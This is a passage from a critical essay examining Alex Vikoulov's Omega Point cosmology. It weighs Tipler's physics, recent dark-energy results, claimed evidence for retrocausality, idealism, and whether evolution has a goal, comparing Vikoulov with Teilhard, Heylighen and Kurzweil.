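Tipler starts from unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that a complete description of the universe at one time fixes its description at every other time. Stephen Hawking had argued that a black hole would break this rule if it evaporated completely, because the information inside would vanish. Black holes would have time to evaporate if the universe expanded forever, so Tipler concludes that the universe must stop expanding and recollapse. He then argues that the collapse must leave no event horizons, which are boundaries that cut some regions off from others. Horizons would force the information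 in the universe toward zero near the end, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

A collapse without horizons is extremely unlikely to happen by chance, so Tipler proposes that intelligent life would bring it about. Our descendants would steer the collapsing universe so that light could circle it first in one direction and then in another, infinitely many times. The collapse would also power their thinking. As the universe shrinks, its gravitational energy becomes more and more negative, which releases unlimited usable energy. If each thought took half as long as the one before, infinitely many thoughts would fit into a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1.

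The scheme is ingenious, but the argument that it must happen is weak. Hawking gave up his claim about lost information in 2004, and without that claim there is no need for a collapse. It is even odder to conclude that life must arrange a collapse without horizons because one would be almost impossible otherwise. The natural conclusion is that such a collapse probably won't happen.

The cosmologist George Ellis reviewed Tipler's book *The Physics of Immortality* in 1994 and called it a "masterpiece of pseudoscience", as Clément Vidal recounts in *The Beginning and the End* (2013). Ellis objected that Tipler speculated without the usual discipline of science and philosophy. In 1998, astronomers found a much more concrete problem with Tipler's theory.

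In 1998 two teams studying distant supernovae announced that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a positive cosmological constant, a fixed amount of energy in every cubic metre of empty space. A universe dominated by this energy expands forever. Tipler accepts that his theory would be false if the acceleration never stopped.

Tipler replies that our descendants will stop the acceleration. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7 percent of its mass as energy, so he expects them to find a way to annihilate matter and use all of it. He argues that the surplus of matter over antimatter sustains the energy of empty space, so removing the matter would cancel the acceleration and let the universe recollapse. This would have to happen everywhere, including in regions too distant for us ever to reach, so Tipler infers that other intelligent species live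 there and will do the same. Cosmologists have not adopted his link between matter and acceleration, and the only reason to expect these other species is that his theory fails without them.

Vikoulov also cites the Oxford physicist David Deutsch as a supporter of Tipler. Deutsch defended the physics of Tipler's theory, though not its theology, in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), one year before the supernova results. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he wrote that observation had ruled the theory out. Vikoulov's essay appeared years later but mentions only the earlier book.

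Vikoulov cites both Tipler and Strominger in support of the same Omega Point, but their accounts of the universe are incompatible. Strominger's extension of his theory requires the universe to expand forever, while Tipler's theory requires the expansion to reverse.

### What the new dark-energy results change

Deutsch's rejection may now look slightly too confident. In 2025, galaxy maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona suggested that dark energy, the name for whatever drives the acceleration, is weakening. Combined with one supernova catalogue and measurements of the early universe's afterglow, the maps differed from the predictions for constant dark energy by 4.2 sigma, a mismatch that chance alone would produce about once in 37,000 tries.

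The evidence has since weakened. After astronomers recalibrated the supernovae, the figure fell to 3.2 sigma, a result expected by chance about once in 700 tries, according to *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026). Using newer data on the afterglow, *SPT-3G D1* (2026) found less than 3 sigma for two of the three main supernova catalogues. The review *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) calls the result a "dataset-dependent indication rather than a settled discovery".

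A more radical claim is that the expansion has already stopped accelerating. *Strong Progenitor Age-bias in Supernova Cosmology. II* (2025) argues that a supernova's corrected brightness depends on the age of the star that exploded, which would distort the distances astronomers infer. *Old Universe, Young SNe Ia* (2026) tested this with 6,983 galaxies and found an effect consistent with zero. Lea (2026) reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* that the acceleration had survived the challenge, but the dispute continues, and *Still non-accelerating* (2026) defends the correction against other critics.

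Weaker dark energy wouldn't be enough to make the universe collapse. Its density would have to keep falling until it became negative, as *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) explains. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) fits a model of this kind to the data and finds that the universe ends in a crunch, but the fit relies on supernova measurements from before the recalibration. In *Dark energy could be fading* (November 2026), Schilling still described a crunch as a "remote possibility".

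The new results therefore make Tipler's scenario slightly more plausible. An ordinary crunch would destroy everything in the universe, and an Omega Point would still require life to reach every part of the universe and steer the collapse.

### Whether the future can cause the past

If a mind at the end of time created the Big Bang, later events must be able to help cause earlier ones. This is called retrocausality, and Vikoulov says that the psychologist Daryl Bem of Cornell University has published "rigorous evidence" for it.

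Bem reported nine experiments in 2011. In the first, 100 students looked at two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position at random only after each guess, so students who beat chance would seem to be sensing the future. They found erotic pictures 53.1 percent of the time, against the 50 percent expected by luck, but did no better than chance with other pictures. Over roughly 1,560 erotic trials, luck alone would typically shift the result by about 1.3 percentage points, so this small effect could easily be a fluke.

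In 2023 Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues published a much larger replication. Believers and sceptics agreed on the design beforehand, the researchers registered their analysis in advance, and the software made the data public as it came in. More than 2,000 people made nearly 38,000 guesses and were right 49.89 percent of the time. With that many guesses, luck would typically shift the result by about a quarter of a percentage point, so an effect of the size Bem reported would have been easy to see. Bem and colleagues had earlier pooled 90 experiments and found a small positive effect, but the replication deserves more weight because a pooled result can inherit the flaws of the studies in it.

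Vikoulov's other main evidence is the physicist John Wheeler's delayed-choice experiment. A half-silvered mirror gives a photon two possible paths. At the far end, the experimenter can put a detector on each path, and each then fires half the time. Or the experimenter can insert a second half-silvered mirror to recombine the paths. With the right alignment, every photon then reaches the same detector, which shows that both paths contributed. The experimenter chooses after the photon has passed the first mirror, so it can look as if the experimenter is deciding afterwards whether the photon took one path or both. Vincent Jacques and colleagues carried out the experiment in 2007, with paths 48 metres long, and got the results that quantum mechanics predicts.

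The calculation runs forward in time. After the first mirror, the photon has an amplitude of 1/√2 on each path, whatever the experimenter does later. An amplitude is a number whose squared size gives a probability, so without a second mirror, the detector on each path fires with probability 1/2. With the second mirror in place, each path contributes an amplitude of size 1/2 at each detector. These add up to 1 at one detector and cancel at the other. The late choice changes what happens at the end of the route, and nothing earlier has to change. The puzzle arises only if we assume that the photon had to commit to one path or both at the first mirror, which standard quantum mechanics does not require.

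Some philosophers and physicists favour retrocausal interpretations of quantum mechanics for other reasons, and the experiment doesn't rule them out. But nobody can use quantum effects to send a message into the past, and designing a universe from its end would seem to take much more control than sending a message.

Tipler has a better argument than either of Vikoulov's examples. Because of unitarity, the future state of the universe fixes its past just as the past fixes its future, so he thinks physics allows causes to run in both directions. The mathematics is right, but you can also calculate where a billiard ball was a second ago from its position and speed now, and that doesn't mean its present state caused its earlier one.

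### The cosmology as a form of idealism

Vikoulov could give up all this evidence and keep his most basic belief. In a 2018 essay for Ecstadelic Media Group, he granted that his view "could be construed as metaphysical", but said it followed from "undeniable logic" and quantum theory. He would do better to drop the appeal to quantum theory and defend the view as idealism, the position that consciousness is the basic reality and matter is how it appears to us.

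Idealism is a serious position with a long history. We know our own experiences directly and infer the existence of matter from them. Physics describes how matter behaves but arguably not what it is in itself, and nobody has explained how unconscious matter could produce experience. Idealists avoid that problem, but they have to explain why one universal mind seems to be billions of separate ones, and why none of us can read the others' thoughts. Vikoulov answers that we are "avatars" of the larger mind, but that term doesn't explain either fact.

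This form of idealism predicts nothing that ordinary physics doesn't. It fits a universe that expands forever as well as one that collapses, and it could still be true if the Syntellect never appeared. It also doesn't imply an Omega Point, since a universal mind could exist without evolving toward anything.

To get a prediction, Vikoulov would have to say how the simulation works. In 2012 Silas Beane and colleagues gave an example, calculating that if our universe were a simulation on a cubic grid, the most energetic cosmic rays might favour certain directions. Vikoulov sympathizes with a theory in which space consists of pixels one Planck length (about 10^−35 metres) across, but the cosmic rays observed so far could reveal only a grid many millions of times coarser.

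## Whether evolution has a goal: Vikoulov compared with Teilhard, Heylighen and Kurzweil

Idealism leaves open whether history is going anywhere, but Vikoulov is sure that it is. His 2025 essay for Ecstadelic Media Group promises "a re-enchantment of our narrative with purpose and direction". Purpose and direction are different things, and people who say that evolution has a direction may be making any of four claims:

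1. Some quantity, such as the complexity of living things, tends to rise over time (a trend).
2. The system moves toward the same state from many different starting points (an attractor).
3. Evolution produces organisms that pursue goals (teleonomy).
4. The end state helps to cause the process that leads to it (a final cause).

Only a final cause would give evolution itself a purpose. Vikoulov's theory requires one, but most of the evidence he and his predecessors cite supports the weaker claims.

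### Why complexity rises

The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago, but people disagree about why. In *On the evolutionary dynamics of complexity and consciousness* (2026), the Cornell psychologist Shimon Edelman reviews the explanations. He takes complexity to mean the number of different kinds of parts in a system, such as the cell types in an animal.

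The simplest explanation is that life started near the minimum, so random change had more room to go up than down. Suppose 16 lineages each start with one kind of part. At every step a lineage gains or loses one kind with equal chance, except that a lineage with only one kind can't lose it and stays as it is. After four steps, we should expect about this:

| Kinds of part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
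| Lineages | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The average has risen from 1 to about 2.2 and the maximum to 5, although nothing favoured complexity at any step. The simplest lineages are still the most common, much as bacteria vastly outnumber animals. Darwin wrote in a notebook of 1838–39 that there was "no necessary tendency in the simple animals to become complicated".

Daniel McShea and Robert Brandon argue that complexity would tend to rise even without a minimum. Parts that start out identical pick up different inherited changes, so they become less alike unless something prevents it. Another explanation is that if complex arrangements far outnumber simple ones, a system that changes at random will spend most of its time in complex ones. This is a good argument wherever complex arrangements are more numerous, which biologists have to show case by case.

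Natural selection can also favor greater complexity. In 1976 Peter Saunders and Mae-Wan Ho argued that removing a part from a well-adapted organism will usually harm it, because otherwise the organism would already have done better without that part. Adding a part will usually harm it too, but occasionally helps, so the changes that survive tend to be additions. Selection can also remove parts, as it did when tapeworms lost their guts. Edelman accepts that the tendency toward complexity is neither universal nor one-way.

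He proposes that basic awareness, such as the taste of wine, evolves toward greater complexity for the same reasons. His proposal is close to Teilhard's law of complexity-consciousness, but it has no Omega Point. It concerns the brains of individual animals and gives no reason to expect those brains to join.

### Why an attractor does not pull

In the same 2025 essay, Vikoulov describes the Omega Point as an "attractor state" in which the universe would be as complex, conscious and coherent as possible. In mathematics, an attractor is only a state that a system approaches, although the word suggests something that pulls.

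Starting from 0, the rule "halve the number and add 1" gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on. Both sequences approach 2 because each step halves the distance to 2. If the number is 2 + d, the next one is (2 + d)/2 + 1 = 2 + d/2.

Each step depends only on the present number, so you can work out the next one without knowing where the sequence is heading. The sequence also never reaches 2. Now suppose that after 1.75 we change the rule to "halve the number and add 3". The sequence continues with 3.875 and 4.9375 and approaches 6. The steps up to 1.75 are the same as before even though the destination has changed, so the destination did not produce them.

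Vikoulov goes on to call the Omega Point "an immanent presence guiding evolution", which is "pulling us toward transcendence". This makes it a final cause, and calling it an attractor does nothing to support that claim. He had used similar language years earlier in *Evolution of the Mind from Noosphere to the Omega Point* (2016), which reports the view of Terence McKenna, an American writer on psychedelics, that a "universal attractor" pulls evolution from ahead rather than causes pushing it from behind. A few lines later, Vikoulov writes that the laws of physics dictate our arrival at the Cybernetic Singularity, but if they do, no such pull is needed to get us there.

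He hasn't shown that the Omega Point is an attractor in the ordinary sense either. He would have to say which quantities describe the state of the universe and how they change, then show that a wide range of starting points lead to the same end. Cosmologists can do this for an expanding universe with constant dark energy, which approaches a cold, nearly empty state.

### Goals in organisms and machines

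Organisms do things for a purpose. Biologists introduced the word "teleonomy" in the 1950s for this kind of goal-directedness, so that they could say hearts exist to pump blood without implying that anyone intended it. Hearts pump blood well because animals with better hearts left more offspring, an explanation that involves only past events.

Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, argues that goal-directed behaviour requires no backward causation. He defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, meaning a state that a system must keep using energy to maintain. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl therefore has no goal. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* gives the standard example of a thermostat, which keeps a room warm by responding to the current temperature. A living human body similarly uses energy to stay near 37°C. A corpse also reaches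 a predictable temperature, that of the room, but uses no energy to maintain it.

Researchers disagree about which systems count as goal-directed. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) studies Lenia, a computer simulation in which lifelike patterns move and recover from disturbances. These patterns pass many of the usual tests for goal-directedness, but Lenia has no explicit energy variable, so Heylighen's definition excludes them. The paper considers a scale based on the complexity of a system's attractors, which would include both balls in bowls and Lenia's patterns. *A Matter of Time* (2026) adds that a system can return to the state that keeps it going without anticipating anything.

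The philosopher Marcin Poręba argues in *Teleology, backward causation, and the nature of concepts* (2022) that the various meanings of teleology depend on backward causation. This is hard to accept as a claim about mechanism, because an engineer can explain everything a thermostat does from its wiring and the current temperature.

People can also pursue goals they have imagined. An architect's drawing guides builders before the house exists. A vision of a planetary mind could guide its builders in the same way, but the cause would then be their present belief, which might be wrong.

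History does not necessarily have a purpose just because people do. Wilson gives the example of the Nuer, an African people who were slowly replacing their neighbours, the Dinka, when Europeans arrived. Members of both groups raised cattle, married and made alliances deliberately, but there is no evidence that anyone on either side knew the replacement was happening. In a reply to Wilson, Vidal calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that evolution has a goal because the organisms it produces have goals.

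### Where the four authors stand

Teilhard openly believed in a final cause. The theologian Ilia Delio, in another reply to Wilson, describes Teilhard's Omega as "autonomous, actual, irreversible, and transcendent". "Actual" means that Omega already exists, and Delio adds that it is independent of time and space. A God outside time can draw people by love at every moment, so Teilhard doesn't need a future event to affect the past. This avoids the physical problems of retrocausality, but it also means that no physical experiment could count against his view.

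Commentators disagree about whether Teilhard thought success was certain. The psychologist Michael Price says that in Teilhard's view evolution is predestined to reach Omega. Delio points to a postscript in which Teilhard described the final success of humanity's collective step as "by no means certain". The two readings are compatible if Omega itself is secure but humanity may fail to reach it.

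In *The Alpha Point vs the Omega Point* (2019), Vikoulov reads Teilhard as a pantheist, someone who identifies God with the universe. He relies on a Latin phrase at the end of *The Future of Man*, meaning that God will be all in all, and concludes that Teilhard saw us as "God incarnates". But the phrase comes from Saint Paul, and Teilhard had already explained in *The Phenomenon of Man* how he understood it. He wrote that minds become one with God through love, which keeps them distinct, not through "God becoming all".

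Teilhard did invite some confusion by calling his own view "a superior form of 'pantheism'". His friend Pierre Charles insisted, in a note printed with Teilhard's noosphere essay, that the essay is not opposed to "Divine Transcendence". The note is weaker evidence because Teilhard didn't write it, and Vidal (2021), in *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*, thinks Charles was protecting him from religious critics.

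Teilhard would have had good reason to reject Vikoulov's reading, because love requires at least two beings, and if every person is really the same being, there is no one else to unite with. Vikoulov takes from Hindu texts the idea that souls have "no separate existence" from universal consciousness, and he expects civilization to "feel like one nerve". A nerve carries signals without thinking, but Teilhard wanted each person to remain a centre of thought. He warned that people who merely coordinate, like meshing gear-wheels, become mechanical.

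Heylighen keeps much of Teilhard's law but replaces the explanation. In his 2023 reply to Wilson, he says specialization and cooperation reinforce each other. Cells that can rely on others for food are free to specialize, and specialized cells then need one another more. He treats consciousness as the range of things a system can sense and make sense of. A bacterium detects what is just outside its wall, a dog may remember yesterday, and people think about the Big Bang. A wider range helps an organism find opportunities and avoid danger, so he expects natural selection to keep extending it. But this too is only a tendency, because senses take energy to maintain, and fish living in dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes.

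Kurzweil extends a technological trend into the future. He sometimes sounds like Teilhard, and in *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that evolution moves "inexorably" toward a conception of God without ever quite reaching it. But like the number 2 in the sequence above, this God is where the trend leads and doesn't cause it. His forecast also doesn't require everyone to become one mind, since billions of people could extend their brains and remain separate.

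Vikoulov combines Kurzweil's trend with a final cause, which he explains sometimes by retrocausality and sometimes by simulation. A simulator's plan would shape the universe from the beginning, so it would need no retrocausality inside the simulation, but the universe's direction would then come from design rather than from the future.

| | What drives the process | Where it leads | How certain the outcome is | What becomes of the individual |
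|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Teilhard** | Growing complexity and consciousness, with Omega drawing minds by love | Union with a God who already exists | Omega is certain, but humanity may fail | Remains distinct and becomes more fully a person |
| **Heylighen** | Variation, selection and self-organization | A planetary superorganism, with no final state | Likely but not guaranteed | Remains a separate agent, but depends more on others |
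| **Kurzweil** | Accelerating returns in information technology | Intelligence throughout the universe | He is confident, but the trend could stop | Continues as an enhanced mind |
| **Vikoulov** | Technology, retrocausality and a simulation run by the Omega Point | A universal mind that is also the source of the universe | "Inevitable" | Turns out to be an "avatar" of the universal mind |

Vikoulov's view that the outcome is inevitable is hard to reconcile with the end of his 2025 essay, where he tells readers that "the pen is in our hands". He could answer that people choose how they reach that outcome, but they still couldn't change it.

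### The 2023 exchange over Teilhard

In 2023 the journal *Religion, Brain & Behavior* published Wilson's defence of Teilhard and six replies to it. The exchange was about Teilhard, but much of it also applies to Vikoulov.

Price made the most direct attack on Teilhard's teleology. He argued that selection is the only natural process known to produce things with functions. Selection acts on organisms, so hearts and eyes can have functions, but nothing comparable is known to have acted on evolution as a whole. Teilhard relied on what Price called "transcendent teleology", in which supernatural powers cause natural events for a purpose. Price thought this made Teilhard's system attractive as religion but disqualified it as science.

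Vidal, who is more sympathetic, rejected three of the supports on which Teilhard rested his view of evolution:

- **Radial energy**, an inner spiritual energy that was supposed to drive matter toward greater consciousness.
- **Final causes**, which modern science does not accept as explanations.
- **Orthogenesis**, the theory that evolution has a built-in direction, which biologists abandoned in favour of natural selection.

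But Vidal thought biologists should still study direction in evolution. We can predict that rain on a mountain will tend to run downhill without predicting the path of each drop. He wanted researchers to bring together the known mechanisms that could give evolution a direction, such as arms races between species and changes that are hard to reverse. In his 2021 commentary, he also objected to Teilhard's word "culmination" because it implies that evolution is heading toward a single highest point.

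Vidal asked what would happen if we replayed the history of life from the start, a question made famous by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Wilson answered that separate organisms would again combine into larger ones, given enough time, but that a species with human-like language might never appear. Even if one did, it might never cooperate across a planet. He accepted that evolution has a large-scale direction, but wrote that there is "nothing inevitable" about a benign global superorganism.

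Wilson also suggested that scientists had scorned Teilhard because his ideas clashed with the individualism of the late twentieth century. That may explain some of the hostility, but it doesn't rebut Price's argument. Wilson's distinction between long and short periods is more useful. Life remained at the bacterial stage for about two billion years, so even if there is a trend toward larger cooperative units, we can infer almost nothing from it about 2045.

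### Which objections apply to Vikoulov

Some of these criticisms are more damaging to Teilhard than to Vikoulov. Vikoulov doesn't need radial energy, and his 2025 essay accepts the usual role of mutation and natural selection in the history of life, although he adds that evolution does not proceed "just blindly". The objection to final causes applies to both men. Teilhard can't avoid it by calling his system theology, since he presented *The Phenomenon of Man* as a scientific treatise.

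Vikoulov's final cause is easier to challenge than Teilhard's because he says that physics and psychology support it. His evidence for retrocausality is weak, which counts directly against him, while Teilhard's timeless Omega never depended on it. Vikoulov also has a harder time explaining why anyone should welcome the outcome. Teilhard promised that people would keep their individuality, which many of them would most fear losing.

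Heylighen and Kurzweil can accept everything that Price and Vidal say about final causes, because both a global brain and Kurzweil's enhanced minds could develop in a universe with no purpose. Their forecasts could fail for more ordinary reasons, such as the free-rider problem for Heylighen and a slowdown in technology for Kurzweil.

Price leaves open one way for evolution to have a purpose. If universes reproduced and passed on their traits with some variation, those best at reproducing would become the most common. If they reproduced through intelligent life, producing intelligence could be a function of the universe, just as pumping blood is a function of the heart. Vikoulov comes close to this idea when he suggests that advanced civilizations create new universes as virtual worlds. Price admits that a goal-directed evolutionary process has no real empirical support, but this version doesn't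 require a future goal to draw evolution toward it.

But it would require a population of universes with ancestors and descendants. Vikoulov thinks it more likely that the Omega Point creates the universe that gives rise to it. Selection could not operate in that single loop, because there would be no alternatives to select from.
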